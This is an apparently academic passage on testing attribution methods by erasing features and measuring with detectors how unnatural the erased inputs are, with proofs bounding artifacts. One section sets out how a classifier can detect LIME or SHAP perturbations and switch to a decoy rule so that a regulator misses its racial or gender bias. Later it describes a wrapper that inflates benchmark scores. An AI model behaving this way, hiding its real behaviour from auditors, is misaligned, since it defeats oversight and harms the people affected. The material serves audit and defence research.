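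The erased inputs should be the ones that the erasure test produces. A detector trained on reviews with random words missing may do badly on reviews that have lost the words an attribution method ranked highest, and its accuracy on the first kind doesn't show how far the second kind is from unerased reviews. Accuracy also depends on how much is erased. If a detector scores 0.55 when 5% of the words are missing and 0.95 when half are, an even mixture gives 0.75, which is far from both scores. Nebioglu and colleagues found that a detector with a pooled accuracy of 0.811 did far worse on small edits, although these made up three quarters of their images. Reporting accuracy separately for each erasure size avoids this problem.

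The detector can work on raw words or pixels, or on the internal features that the model under test computes from them. No transformation can increase the distance between the distributions of erased and original inputs, so moving to features can only lower the best possible accuracy or leave it unchanged. This loss may be welcome in an erasure test, because a difference that has vanished by some layer cannot affect the score if everything later in the model depends only on that layer. This reasoning does not apply to features from an unrelated network, and Liu and colleagues caution that features learned for another task may not capture the relevant difference. In practice, a detector may still score higher on features than on raw inputs, because features are easier to learn from. Lu and colleagues, for example, condense 10 to 15 seconds of driving, with up to 128 other road users, into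 64 numbers before they run their detector.

### When one cue is enough

If natural film reviews never contain the mask token, a detector can classify every review correctly just by checking for that token, so the distance is exactly 1. This is true whether a masked review has lost every second word or only a single "the". Checking for a uniform grey patch in a photograph works almost as well, since few natural photographs contain a sharp-edged block of identical pixels. In both cases, the accuracy gives no information about the rest of the input.

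The cue a detector relies on can be much harder to spot. Nebioglu and colleagues studied detectors of inpainting, in which a generative model fills a hole in a photograph. Many such models compress the whole image into a code and then decode it, which slightly changes the fine detail outside the hole too. When the researchers restored the original pixels outside the hole and left the generated content untouched, the accuracy of one detector fell from 0.942 to 0.554, and that of two commercial detectors fell from above 0.91 to about 0.55. The researchers had saved all versions of each image through the same JPEG step, so differences in file compression could not explain the result.

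They then varied the components separately. The first of these detectors labelled 91% of real photographs as fake when they had only been compressed and decoded, with nothing erased or generated. Replacing all the generated content with real content changed the rate of "fake" answers by only about one percentage point. The detector had learned to recognise a processing step and hardly responded to the generated content. The detectors that scored 0.554 had not trained on restored images, so that accuracy does not establish that such images are nearly indistinguishable from real ones. Further training that included restored images brought small gains.

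The same problem can arise when an erasure test uses generated fill-ins. If the generative model re-renders the whole image, it also changes the pixels the test is supposed to keep, and a detector may respond only to those changes. Pasting the original pixels back removes this cue and improves the test, because only the erased region then differs from the original image.

Several methods can show whether a detector relies on a single cue. Friedman recommended using decision trees to examine a difference after a test has found one, because a tree's rules are readable. If a tree reaches full accuracy by checking only for the mask token, the cue is immediately visible in its rules. Rong and colleagues gave their detector the more detailed task of identifying which pixels had been filled in. On small colour photographs, it found pixels with a fixed fill-in value far more easily than pixels estimated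 from their neighbours with some noise added.

Mask tokens can also appear in both classes. A detector could learn to distinguish reviews whose highest-ranked words are masked from reviews with the same number of words masked at random. The presence of mask tokens then doesn't reveal the label, so any accuracy above 1/2 must come from which words are missing.

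## What did the attacks on LIME and SHAP show?

A detector can also be part of a model. Slack and colleagues built classifiers that run a detector on every input and switch to a different rule when it flags the input as altered. They wanted to show that the owner of a discriminatory model could get it past a regulator who inspects it with LIME or SHAP. In their experiments, the same altered inputs misled the two methods about some models but not others, so an input being detectable is not enough to make the attributions misleading.

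### A model with a detector inside

The regulator in this scenario can send records to the model and read its answers, but can't look inside it. LIME and SHAP need only this access, but they query the model on altered copies of records, which are easy to recognise. Slack and colleagues compressed records of criminal defendants and LIME's altered copies to two dimensions with principal component analysis, a standard way to summarise many columns in a few. Even in two dimensions, the copies were distributed visibly differently from the real records.

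The combined model has a biased rule $b$, a harmless rule $h$ and a detector that chooses between them:

$$e(x) = \begin{cases} b(x) & \text{if the detector labels } x \text{ natural} \\ h(x) & \text{if the detector labels } x \text{ altered} \end{cases}$$

Slack and colleagues tried the attack on three datasets. COMPAS covers 6,172 defendants in Broward County, Florida, and the task is to label each defendant's risk of reoffending as high or low. Communities and Crime covers 1,994 US communities, and the task is to predict whether violent crime is above the median. German Credit covers 1,000 loan applicants, and the task is to label each as a good or bad customer.

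The biased rule used a single column and ignored the rest. On COMPAS it labelled African-American defendants high-risk and everyone else low-risk. On Communities and Crime it used the white share of the population, and on German Credit it used gender. The harmless rule used a decoy, a feature with no obvious connection to discrimination. For the first two datasets the decoy was an added column of random zeros and ones, and for German Credit it was an existing column, the loan rate as a percentage of income. Some runs used two random columns, and the prediction then depended on whether their values differed.

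To train the detector, the researchers altered the training records the way the targeted method would. For LIME, they added random noise to every feature, as LIME's version for tabular data does. For SHAP, they chose some of the features at random and replaced their values with those of typical records (the centres of ten clusters). They then trained a random forest of 100 trees to distinguish real records from altered ones. They kept 10% of each dataset for testing.

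### What the explanations showed

When Slack and colleagues applied LIME and SHAP to the biased rule without the detector, both methods identified the sensitive feature. With the combined model, their explanations changed. For one defendant, LIME's coefficient for race went from −0.42 to 0.0, and its coefficient for the decoy feature went from 0.0 to 0.42.

The table gives the results with one decoy. The first two columns of figures show how often the attack moved the sensitive feature out of first place. The last two show how often the combined model matched the biased rule's predictions on real test records.

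| Dataset | Displaced, LIME | Displaced, SHAP | Agreement, model aimed at LIME | Agreement, model aimed at SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 100% | 84% | 100% | 91% |
| Communities and Crime | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| German Credit | 91% | 85% | 100% | 80% |

The attack on LIME worked almost perfectly. LIME ranked the decoy feature first for every test record in COMPAS and in Communities and Crime, even though the model still discriminated on real records exactly as before.

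The attack on SHAP was weaker than it looks from the percentages. Race stayed in first place for 16% of the COMPAS test records, about 100 of 617, so a regulator who explained more than a handful of cases would have noticed it. With two decoys, the attack moved the sensitive feature out of first place in only 67% of COMPAS cases and 71% of Communities and Crime cases. Slack and colleagues attribute this to the requirement that SHAP values add up to the difference between the model's prediction for the record and its average prediction. When no single feature accounts for that difference, SHAP spreads the credit over several, and race can keep the largest share.

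The agreement figures for SHAP also show how often the detector wrongly flagged real records as altered. When it did, the model used the random decoy's output, which matches the biased rule half the time by chance. Agreement of 91% on COMPAS therefore implies that the detector wrongly flagged about 18% of real defendants, and agreement of 75% on Communities and Crime implies that it wrongly flagged about half of the communities. SHAP missed the bias of the Communities and Crime model in every test case, but the model applied the biased rule to only about half of them.

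An erasure test on the COMPAS model would go wrong in the same way. If the race rule labels a defendant high-risk, the defendant's decoy value is 0, and the detector makes no mistakes, then the score for "high risk" is 1. When the defendant's age is replaced with the average age, the detector flags the record, the model switches to the decoy rule, and the score falls to 0, although neither rule uses age. Every natural completion keeps the defendant's race and so would score 1. The erasure therefore removed no information that affects the score, and the whole drop of 1 is an artifact. The same test on the race rule alone would produce an identical, equally detectable record, but the drop would be 0.

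### How good the detector has to be

Slack and colleagues trained a series of detectors of varying quality on COMPAS and recorded how often LIME and SHAP still ranked race first. LIME kept ranking race first until the detector's F1 score passed about 0.8, then failed almost completely. SHAP began ranking race first less often at an F1 of about 0.45, but the decline was gradual, and only a very accurate detector hid race completely.

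Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025), in *SHLIME*, repeated the experiment with the original code and got nearly the same curves. LIME's fell sharply above an F1 of 0.75, and SHAP's fell gradually from about 0.5. They also tried multiplying each feature's LIME and SHAP scores together. The product ranked race first in more than 80% of cases until F1 reached about 0.75, and then declined gradually. But they acknowledge that nobody had trained a detector against the product, so it may seem robust only because the attack was aimed at something else.

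The sudden fall for LIME probably comes from measuring success by rank. LIME gives the larger coefficient to whichever feature, race or the decoy, determines the output for most of its altered copies. When each determines about half of the outputs, a small improvement in the detector can therefore reverse the ranking for nearly every record at once.

These thresholds don't convert into distances between distributions, because even a detector that flags every input can have a fairly high F1. A model with that detector would never apply the race rule, so LIME and SHAP explanations that ignored race would be correct. This would still count as a successful attack in the sensitivity study, which measured only how often race ranked first, although a real attack also has to keep the model biased on natural records.

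*Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (Carmichael and Scheirer, 2022) rebuilt the attack on the same three datasets and reported balanced accuracy, which is easier to interpret. Its detectors scored 0.99 against LIME's copies on all three, so the total variation distance is at least 0.98. Against SHAP's copies they scored 0.82 on COMPAS, 0.71 on German Credit and 0.85 on Communities and Crime, which implies distances of at least 0.64, 0.42 and 0.70. SHAP's copies are harder to recognise because each keeps some of the original record's values. Even an accuracy of 0.71 was enough for the attack to distort SHAP's explanations while the model agreed with the biased rule on 83% of real records.

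### Altered copies that are harder to recognise

If the attack depends on detection, more realistic copies should weaken it. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja (2021) tested this in *Better Sampling in Explanation Methods Can Prevent Dieselgate-like Deception*. (Dieselgate involved cars whose software detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them.) They replaced the usual copies with samples from three data generators, which learn the distribution of the training data and produce similar records. One generator used a random forest, one used a network of bell-shaped clusters (an RBF network), and one used a variational autoencoder, a neural network that compresses records and reconstructs them.

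They also retrained the attacker's detector on samples from each generator, which is the more demanding test because an attacker may well know about the defence. The next table shows how often LIME ranked the sensitive feature first when the attacker used one decoy.

| Samples used by LIME | Detector trained on | COMPAS | German Credit | Communities and Crime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual noise | Usual noise | 0% | 0% | 0% |
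| RBF generator | Usual noise | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| RBF generator | RBF generator | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Forest generator | Usual noise | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Forest generator | Forest generator | 100% | 92% | 0% |

The RBF generator protected LIME only against a detector trained on the wrong samples. The forest generator still worked on two of the datasets after the detector was retrained. The autoencoder did worse than both others on COMPAS and German Credit, and the researchers suspect they chose its settings badly.

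Results for SHAP were mixed. On COMPAS, the forest generator raised the share of cases in which race ranked first from 43% to 93% against the original attack, but the share fell to 20% after the attacker retrained. On German Credit, the corresponding share rose from 10% to 28%, then fell to zero after retraining. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja point out that SHAP inserts generated values into the original record, which can produce an unnatural combination even when the generated record is realistic by itself. With LIME, they used whole generated records.

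Neither the RBF nor the forest generator helped LIME at all on Communities and Crime. Many columns in that dataset are shares of a whole, such as the white and Asian shares of the population, and related shares have to add up to 1. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja suggest, without testing it, that the generators missed these constraints while the detector learned to check something close to them. The number of features may also matter, because many small errors in a generated record can add up to an obvious difference. Their version of the dataset has 100 features, compared with 7 for COMPAS and 25 for German Credit.

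Realistic samples also limit how often the attack can use its biased rule. A detector trained on the forest generator's output wrongly flags many real records as generated, so the biased rule applied to only 54% of real COMPAS cases in the model aimed at LIME and 43% in the one aimed at SHAP, with the decoy used for the rest. This makes SHAP's 20% look less bad, since race had no influence on more than half of that model's predictions.

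An attacker who accepts less discrimination can still hide it. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja varied how sure the detector had to be that a record was real before the model used the race rule. At the normal threshold of 0.5, LIME with the forest generator ranked race first in 75% of COMPAS cases (in a separate run from the one in the table). At 0.6, the race rule still decided 28% of real cases, but LIME ranked race first in none of them. SHAP with the same generator still ranked race first in 8% of all cases at that threshold. As the researchers say, a few exposed cases would be enough to alert a regulator.

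Another defence draws SHAP's replacement values from records similar to the one being explained. *On Locality of Local Explanation Models* (2021) reports that detectors became much worse at spotting the resulting copies. In a repeat of the COMPAS attack covering only ten people, the decoy no longer affected the explanations, and race received a larger share of the credit than under standard SHAP.

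### What a model can do and what models do

Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, give a mathematical version of the weakness behind these attacks. Suppose that two models agree on every natural input. An explanation method keeps some features of a record, fills in the others at random and averages the model's score over the fill-ins. Let $Q$ be the probability that a filled-in record is one on which the two models agree. Then the two averages can differ by at most

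$$2B\,(1 - Q)$$

where $B$ is the largest absolute value that a score can take. The reason is simple: fill-ins that give natural records contribute no difference, and each of the others contributes at most $2B$. If the score is a probability, two scores can't differ by more than 1, so the limit is $1 - Q$. When every filled-in record is natural, the two models must get the same explanation. When none is, the limit allows any difference at all, and agreement on natural inputs puts no constraint on the explanations. The plain race rule and the combined model aimed at LIME are such a pair. They made the same predictions on every real test record, and LIME's explanations of them had nothing in common.

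A model can behave like this without a separate detector. Frye and colleagues describe a simpler construction for data in which other features determine a person's sex exactly. Wherever the model uses sex, they substitute the formula that computes it from those features. The new model gives the same output for every real person, so it is just as biased, but it no longer uses the sex column. SHAP values based on unnatural combinations of features are then exactly zero for sex. Their fine-tuned census network shows that ordinary training with an added penalty can get close to this result.

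When altered inputs are detectable, someone can build a model whose behaviour on natural inputs cannot be inferred from its behaviour on altered ones. The attacks do not show that a model trained in the ordinary way does this. Slack and colleagues wrote the switch between the two rules into the model by hand, and ordinary training for accuracy does not reward a model for treating altered records differently.

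The explanations of the plain race rule support this reading. LIME's copies of COMPAS records were almost perfectly detectable, yet LIME correctly identified race as the deciding feature as long as the model had no switch. This is only one counterexample, and an easy one, because strange values in other columns can't affect a rule that uses only race, but they can affect a neural network.

Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja used SHAP and LIME to explain four ordinary trained classifiers, including a random forest and a neural network, on three datasets, first with the usual altered copies and then with generated ones. SHAP's explanations changed very little. On COMPAS, the average change in a feature's score was between 0.01 and 0.05. LIME's explanations changed more, by up to 0.2. The small change for SHAP suggests that these classifiers had no hidden second behaviour for its usual copies. The larger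 change for LIME is harder to interpret, because the generators also changed which region around the record LIME was summarising.

### When an auditor should assume the worst

An auditor should assume that a model may contain such a switch if its builder benefits from a clean explanation and could have guessed how the auditor would alter the inputs. A lender seeking approval for a credit model meets both conditions, as does a company defending a risk score in court. So does anyone who submits a method to an erasure-based benchmark, as the wrapper built by Hsia and colleagues shows.

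Keeping the choice of method secret gives some protection. Slack and colleagues found that a model built to fool LIME did not fool SHAP, although models built to fool SHAP had some success against LIME. Changing the settings of a known method gives very little protection. The attack on LIME worked equally well over a wide range of neighbourhood sizes, and the attack on SHAP worked equally well when the auditor used 5 or 15 clusters instead of the 10 it was trained for. A builder could presumably also train one detector on the copies that several methods produce.

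Even a team that sincerely wants a fairer model might fine-tune it until the SHAP value for sex is near zero, and end up with something like Frye and colleagues' altered network. An auditor should therefore be just as cautious whenever someone has trained or selected a model by its explanation scores. A developer studying a model trained only for accuracy has much less reason to suspect a switch.

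In the worst case, an explanation that doesn't show race as important is no evidence that the model is fair. An explanation that ranks race first is still evidence of bias, since a builder has no motive to fake one. The auditor can also check the model's decisions on natural records, which the switch leaves unchanged. The COMPAS model labels essentially every African-American defendant high-risk and nobody else, so a table of its decisions by race would reveal the bias. Subtler discrimination is harder to find this way, because a gap between groups can also come from legitimate features correlated with race.

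Carmichael and Scheirer devised a test to detect the switch. It compares the model's output for each record, real or altered, with its outputs for the most similar real records. If the outputs for altered records differ from those for their neighbours much more often than the outputs for real records do, the model is probably using a second rule. The test separated attacked models from unattacked ones in every experiment. Any cut-off between 0.00 and 0.12 worked for SHAP, but only cut-offs between 0.11 and 0.12 worked for LIME, and a real auditor would have to choose one without knowing which models had been attacked.

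An auditor can also use a detector as a filter. Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, trained a detector as Slack and colleagues did and computed Shapley values only from the copies it accepted as natural. Race ranked first for most of 500 test records from COMPAS and from Communities and Crime, and a decoy ranked first for none. But the auditor here used the same detector as the attacked model, so the filter removed exactly the copies that would have triggered the harmless rule. A real auditor would have to train a separate detector, and the two would disagree about some copies.

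Filtering can distort explanations even when the model has no hidden switch. In a synthetic example with two correlated features, of which the model used only one, the unused feature ranked first for 4% of records after filtering, but for none with ordinary Shapley values. A stricter filter protects better against a hidden switch but causes more distortion when there isn't one.

All of these defences (a generator, a filter and a comparison with neighbours) need a good sample of natural records that the auditor can trust. A model builder who supplies that sample could tamper with it. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja recommend that the law give regulators access to the training data of sensitive models.

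## What do high and low detectability imply mathematically?

Low detectability limits how much erasing features can change a model's average score for one fixed class. High detectability implies nothing about the size of the change, because a model may ignore the differences that make erased inputs detectable. Neither fact applies directly to the score drop in an erasure test, because the class being scored varies between inputs and the drop combines the effects of lost information and erasure artifacts. To limit the artifact effect alone, a detector has to compare erased inputs with natural completions of the same kept features. The first inequality below is standard. The results about labels, completions and masks are derived here, and their examples are invented.

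### The limit for a fixed class

As before, $P$ is the distribution of natural inputs and $Q$ that of erased ones. Let $g(x)$ be the model's score for one fixed class, such as "positive", on a scale from 0 to 1. If $A$ is the accuracy of the best possible detector on equal numbers of both kinds, then

$$\bigl|\,\mathbb{E}_P[g] - \mathbb{E}_Q[g]\,\bigr| \;\le\; 2A - 1$$

The proof turns the score itself into a detector. For an input $x$, answer "natural" with probability $g(x)$ and "erased" otherwise. This is right for a share $\mathbb{E}_P[g]$ of the natural inputs and a share $1 - \mathbb{E}_Q[g]$ of the erased ones, so its accuracy is

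$$\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\bigl(\mathbb{E}_P[g] - \mathbb{E}_Q[g]\bigr)$$

No detector does better than $A$, and the inequality follows. If erasing raises the average score, swap the two answers.

At $A = 0.55$ the limit is 0.10, so the average score for "positive" can't change by more than 0.10 for any model. At $A = 0.92$ the limit is 0.84, which rules out very little. No smaller limit would hold for every model, because a model that scores 1 on inputs the best detector labels "natural" and 0 on all others reaches this one.

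The inequality also sets a minimum detectability for any given change in score. If the average score for "positive" falls from 0.6 to 0.3, some detector must be right at least 65% of the time, whether the fall comes from lost information or from an artifact. If researchers compare several fill-ins and find that the most detectable ones change the score most, they can't conclude that the changes are artifacts, because any large change requires high detectability.

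There is no corresponding lower limit. A model that gives every input a score of 0.5 shows no change even at $A = 1$. Useful models can also ignore a detectable difference. Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, point out that developers often design models to do this, for example by making image classifiers give the same answer when an object moves within the frame. They therefore distinguish harmful changes in the inputs, which may weaken a model's predictions, from changes in general.

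A trained detector estimates detectability only from below, so it can put this limit too low, and more data does not always fix that. *On integral probability metrics, φ-divergences and binary classification* (2009) explains that no estimator of the total variation distance converges to the right value for all distributions. *High Probability Lower Bounds for the Total Variation Distance* (2020) adds that the usual cut-off of 1/2 on a detector's output can be a poor choice, and that a better one reduces the shortfall.

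The one-dimensional benchmark of Lu and colleagues shows that a trained detector's accuracy can put the limit too low. They also measured how often a value exceeded 1.5, which can serve as $g$ here. The share was 0.347 in one version of the data and 0.410 in the other. This gap of 0.063 is within the true limit of just under 0.10, but slightly above the limit of 0.062 calculated from their trained detector's accuracy. The excess is well within sampling error, but a weaker detector would have produced a larger one.

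Bounding this quantity has little practical use, because anyone who can run the model on both sets of inputs can measure the two averages directly. A bound on the artifact would be more useful, since measuring it requires natural completions.

### The original label

An erasure test measures the drop in score for the class the model originally predicted, which is "positive" for some reviews and "negative" for others. The limit for a fixed class therefore doesn't apply to the average score drop.

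Suppose half of all natural reviews are positive and half negative, and the model always gives its predicted class a score of 1. The test erases every word of a review and replaces the text with another review drawn at random from the natural data. The erased reviews then have the same distribution as natural ones, so even the best detector does no better than chance. The average score for "positive" stays at 0.5, as the inequality requires.

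The mean score drop, however, is 0.5, all of it due to lost information. Half of the substitutes have the opposite sentiment, and for those the score for the original class falls from 1 to 0, while for the others it stays at 1. When the test keeps nothing, every natural review is a natural completion, so the completion average is also 0.5. The fixed-class average does not show this drop because the fall in "positive" scores among positive reviews cancels the rise among negative ones.

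Giving the detector the original label as well as the text repairs the inequality. A natural review always matches its label, while a substitute matches it half of the time. The best detector answers "erased" when text and label conflict and "natural" when they agree. It is right about all the natural reviews and half of the substitutes, so its accuracy is 0.75. The limit becomes 2 × 0.75 − 1 = 0.5, which is exactly the mean drop. The same proof works in general, because the score for the original class is a function of the input and the label together:

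$$\text{mean drop} \;\le\; 2A_{\text{label}} - 1$$

But the repair defeats the purpose of the detector. The substitutes are ordinary reviews, so the detector is detecting that the text no longer determines the label, which is the lost information it was meant to exclude. The problem gets worse with more classes. With ten equally common classes, the mean drop in the same example is 0.9 and the labelled detector is right 95% of the time, even though every text is natural.

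The limit $2A_{\text{label}} - 1$ can also be much looser than necessary. *Integral Probability Boundaries* (Kulynych and Asoodeh, 2026) shows that a limit based on a single distance is loose or empty when one of the averages is near 0 or 1, and a model's score for its own prediction is often close to 1 before erasure. The tight limit depends on the best detector's whole ROC curve, which gives the share of one class it recognises at each false-alarm rate on the other. The paper illustrates this with two bell curves one standard deviation apart, for which the best accuracy is 0.69 and the single-distance limit is 0.38. If the average score on one side is 0.95, the ROC curve implies that the average on the other is at least 0.74, so the drop is at most 0.21. If the first average is 0.99, the drop is at most 0.08.

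### A one-way theorem about new domains

The label problem also appears in a well-known theorem about moving a classifier from one kind of data to another. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, asked when a classifier trained on, say, book reviews will work on reviews of kitchen equipment. Write $\varepsilon_S$ for its error rate in the old domain and $\varepsilon_T$ for its error rate in the new one. They proved that

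$$\varepsilon_T \;\le\; \varepsilon_S + d_1 + \text{difference in labelling}$$

Here $d_1$ is twice the total variation distance between the two sets of inputs. The last term is the average difference between the two domains' labels for the same input.

The random substitution of reviews fits this scheme. The old domain consists of natural reviews with the classes that the model predicts for them, so $\varepsilon_S = 0$. The new domain consists of the substitutes with the classes of the reviews they replaced. The texts have the same distribution in both domains, so $d_1 = 0$. But each text in the new domain is equally likely to carry either label, so the difference in labelling is 1/2. The theorem therefore allows an error rate of 1/2, which is the actual rate. A detector that receives only the texts estimates $d_1$ but not the difference in labelling, which accounts for every error.

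Ben-David and colleagues expect that term to be small in their applications, because people praise books and frying pans in much the same words. There is no reason to expect it to be small in an erasure test, because it reflects the lost information that the test is meant to measure.

Like the inequality for a fixed class, the theorem gives a bound in only one direction. It limits how large the new error rate can be, but a very different domain may cause no extra errors. The bound is also looser than necessary. At a detector accuracy of 0.92, $d_1$ is 1.68, which exceeds any possible error rate. Applying the argument from the first proof to errors instead of scores shows that half of $d_1$ is enough, which reduces the term to 0.84.

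Ben-David and colleagues also wanted a distance that people can estimate from data, so they replaced the total variation distance with the largest difference that detectors from a limited class can find. Estimates of this distance are guaranteed to converge as the data grows, but the guarantee needs a lot of data. For linear detectors using 1,600 words and word pairs, with 5,000 reviews from each domain, their allowance for sampling error is about 6.9, while the distance itself cannot exceed 2. Reducing the allowance to 0.1 would take about 47 million reviews from each domain. Finding the linear detector with the fewest errors is also computationally hard, so in practice they used an ordinary trained one.

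Their experiments with Amazon reviews were more encouraging than one would expect from these figures. When they trained sentiment classifiers on reviews of various products and tested them on clothing reviews, the classifiers made more errors if their training reviews were easier to distinguish from the clothing reviews. For books and DVDs, though, the estimated distance alone was well above 1/2, the error rate of a coin toss, so the distance helped rank the sources but not predict the size of the error.

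Simple detectors can be enough to bound the change in a model's average score when the model is equally simple. For a logistic regression, the inputs that score above any given threshold all lie on one side of a flat boundary. The change in the average score for a fixed class is the average, over all thresholds, of the change in the share of inputs scoring above each threshold. The performance of the best linear detector therefore limits that change, even if a neural network could separate the two sets of inputs much better.

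### Comparing erased inputs with natural completions

Since the artifact is the gap between the scores of natural completions and erased inputs, a detector that is meant to limit it should compare those two:

1. Take a natural input, record the class that the model predicts, and choose which features to keep.
2. Draw a natural completion of those features at random.
3. Make the erased input from the same original.
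4. Toss a coin and give the detector either the completion or the erased input, together with the mask (the list of erased positions) and the original label.
5. Ask the detector which of the two it received.

If $A_{\text{comp}}$ is the best possible accuracy in this task, then

$$\text{average size of the artifact} \;\le\; 2A_{\text{comp}} - 1$$

When the fill-in is random, the artifact here means its average over the possible fill-ins.

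The proof applies the first inequality separately to each combination of kept features, mask and label. The completion and the erased input share all three, so none of these helps the detector by itself. Within each combination, the detector has to distinguish two distributions of values for the erased features, and its best possible accuracy limits how much the average scores can differ. Averaging over all the combinations gives the result.

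The label is necessary because it determines which class's score to follow. Without the mask, the inequality would limit only the mean artifact, so a fill-in that raised half of the scores by 0.4 and lowered the other half by 0.4 could satisfy it with a mean of zero. With the mask, the detector can evaluate each combination of kept features separately, so positive and negative artifacts no longer cancel.

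In the example where every review is replaced by another, the completion and the fill-in are both random natural reviews, so the best accuracy is 0.5 and the limit on the average size of the artifact is zero. If the best accuracy were 0.55, the average size would be at most 0.10, and a mean drop of 0.3 would reflect between 0.2 and 0.4 of lost information. Individual reviews could have larger artifacts, since an average of 0.10 is compatible with artifacts of 0.2 in half of the reviews and none in the rest.

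Lin and colleagues use a similar distance to study whether a small change in an input can greatly change its explanation. They prove that any difference between the completion averages of two inputs comes from the change in the kept features and the total variation distance between the two sets of completions. When the features are independent, that distance is zero. If the erased features are independent of the kept ones, the artifact also vanishes for a common kind of fill-in, values drawn from other natural records, because those values are then natural completions.

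Dependence between features has the opposite effect. In an example from Janzing and colleagues, two features are always equal and the model outputs the first. Suppose the two possible values are equally common, and the test keeps the second feature but redraws the first by tossing a coin. The only natural completion restores the original value, but the coin gives the wrong value half of the time. The best detector has an accuracy of 0.75, so the artifact can be at most 0.5, and here it is exactly 0.5.

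### Why a constant fill-in makes the limit empty

If every gap is filled with the same mask token or shade of grey, a detector given the mask only has to check those positions for that constant. A natural completion would pass as erased only if it happened to have the constant in every gap. If the probability of this is $\pi$, the distance between the two distributions is exactly $1 - \pi$.

For a single yes-or-no feature set to "no", $\pi$ might be 1/2, and the limit still rules out some artifacts. For fifty erased words, $\pi$ is practically zero. The accuracy and the limit are then both 1, and because scores run from 0 to 1, the limit doesn't rule anything out. This happens even if the model ignores the fill-in completely and there is no artifact.

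The constant can be an ordinary word. Writing "the" in every gap has the same effect as a mask token, because natural completions almost never consist of fifty copies of "the". With a reserved symbol, anyone can reconstruct both the mask and the kept features from the erased input, so a detector doesn't need to receive the mask separately. Rong and colleagues call such a fill-in invertible.

### When a detector can use the original inputs

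Training a detector requires natural completions, and anyone who has them can run the model on them and measure the artifact directly. The detector is still useful for certifying a fill-in once for many models, because its limit applies to every model whose scores lie between 0 and 1.

The tester does not need to generate natural completions if they choose the mask without looking at the input, for instance by erasing random positions. Every natural input is then already a random completion of its own kept features, so the detector can compare natural inputs with erased ones, receiving a mask with each. Its best accuracy limits the average size of the artifact as long as the fill-in does not depend on the erased values. A blurred patch fails this condition because it is computed partly from those values.

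The detector should not receive the label here. An original input always agrees with its label, but other completions of the kept features may not, so including the label would reintroduce the lost information. With random masks, lost information averages to zero for any fixed class because it is the difference between a score and its conditional average. Any change in the average score for "positive" is therefore entirely artifact, and the first inequality bounds it.

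### Masks chosen by looking at the input

Erasure tests usually use random masks only as a baseline. An attribution method selects which words to erase based on the words themselves, and this selection alone makes the erased inputs detectable.

Even a fill-in drawn from a feature's exact natural distribution can be detectable. For example, a feature might be 0 or 1 with equal probability, be erased only when it is 1, and be replaced by a fair coin toss. On average, half of the ones become zeros while every zero stays as it was, so the share of ones falls from 1/2 to 1/4. The total variation distance is 1/4 and the best accuracy is 0.625. With ten independent features treated the same way, the best accuracy rises to 0.80, and with fifty to about 0.97.

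Film reviews would show the same effect. An erasure test removes praise from positive reviews and criticism from negative ones. Even if a generator filled the gaps with perfectly natural text, the resulting collection would contain too many lukewarm reviews, and a detector could learn to recognise them.

The comparison with natural completions avoids this. The completion and the fill-in are both fair coin tosses when the mask marks the feature as erased, and both are 0 when it marks the feature as kept. The best accuracy a classifier can reach is therefore 0.5.

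The table compares this example with the two earlier ones. In each, the model is fully confident, and in the second it predicts the value of the feature. The middle columns show the best accuracy each of three detectors can achieve.

| What the test does | Natural or erased? | The same, with the original label | Completion or erased, with mask and label | Mean drop | Mean artifact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
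| Redraws every feature | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Redraws a feature only when it is 1 | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Redraws one of two identical features | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The labelled detector is equally accurate on the first and third tests, although the drop is due entirely to lost information in one and entirely to an artifact in the other.

A mask chosen from the input can also carry information. In *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage*, Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024) give an example with two independent features, each 0 or 1, whose sum is the label. The mask reveals only the first feature for the input (1, 1), only the second for (0, 1) and (1, 0), and nothing for (0, 0). Anyone who knows this rule can always reconstruct both features and the label, although the mask hides 62.5% of the values. More generally, *Have We Learned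 to Explain?* (2021) proves that if the input determines the class and there are at least as many features as classes, a learned method can encode the class in its choice of a single feature to reveal for each input. In *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (2024), Puli and colleagues found this kind of encoding in explanations that language models wrote for the sentiment of film reviews.

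Oosterhuis and colleagues prove that a mask reveals nothing extra if and only if the probability of choosing it depends solely on the features it leaves visible. Under this condition, a natural input is a random completion of its visible features, and a detector can use natural inputs in place of generated completions.

A comprehensiveness test almost always breaks the condition. The visible words are the ones that the attribution method ranked low, and the method erased "great" because the word was "great". In a sufficiency test the visible words are the highly ranked ones, so the condition can be met. Oosterhuis and colleagues designed a selection method that meets it. The method reveals features in steps, bases each choice only on the values already revealed, and never hides a feature it has revealed. LIME and SHAP compute their rankings from the whole input, so a detector for erasure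 tests of their explanations needs real or generated completions.

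## Do ordinary models react to the differences a detector finds?

Ordinary models react strongly to some detectable differences and hardly at all to others. Two models that are equally accurate on natural inputs can react very differently to the same kind of erasure. When a detector is almost always right, its accuracy is consistent with an artifact of any size, so only experiments can show how real models behave.

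### The same classifier with and without a detector

Hsia and colleagues measured comprehensiveness for ordinary text classifiers, then put the same classifiers inside a wrapper that exploits a detector. This method resembles the attacks on LIME and SHAP, except that it inflates the explanation's test score without changing the explanation.

The detector is a BERT model that learns from three versions of every text: the original, the 10% of tokens that an attribution method ranks highest, and the text with those tokens deleted. It has to identify the version and, if the text is erased, the class that the classifier predicted for the original. The wrapper then chooses its output:

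- For an original text, it returns the ordinary classifier's output.
- For the highlighted tokens alone, it returns a score of 1 for the original class.
- For the text without those tokens, it returns a score of 0 for the original class.

With a perfect detector, comprehensiveness would reach its maximum, which is the classifier's confidence in the original text. The table gives results for yes-or-no questions (BoolQ), film reviews (Movies), reading comprehension (MultiRC) and fact-checking (FEVER). Integrated gradients and attention are attribution methods, and "random" means the highlighted tokens were chosen at random.

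| Dataset | Explanation | Detector accuracy | Implied distance, at least | Comprehensiveness, ordinary | Comprehensiveness, wrapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
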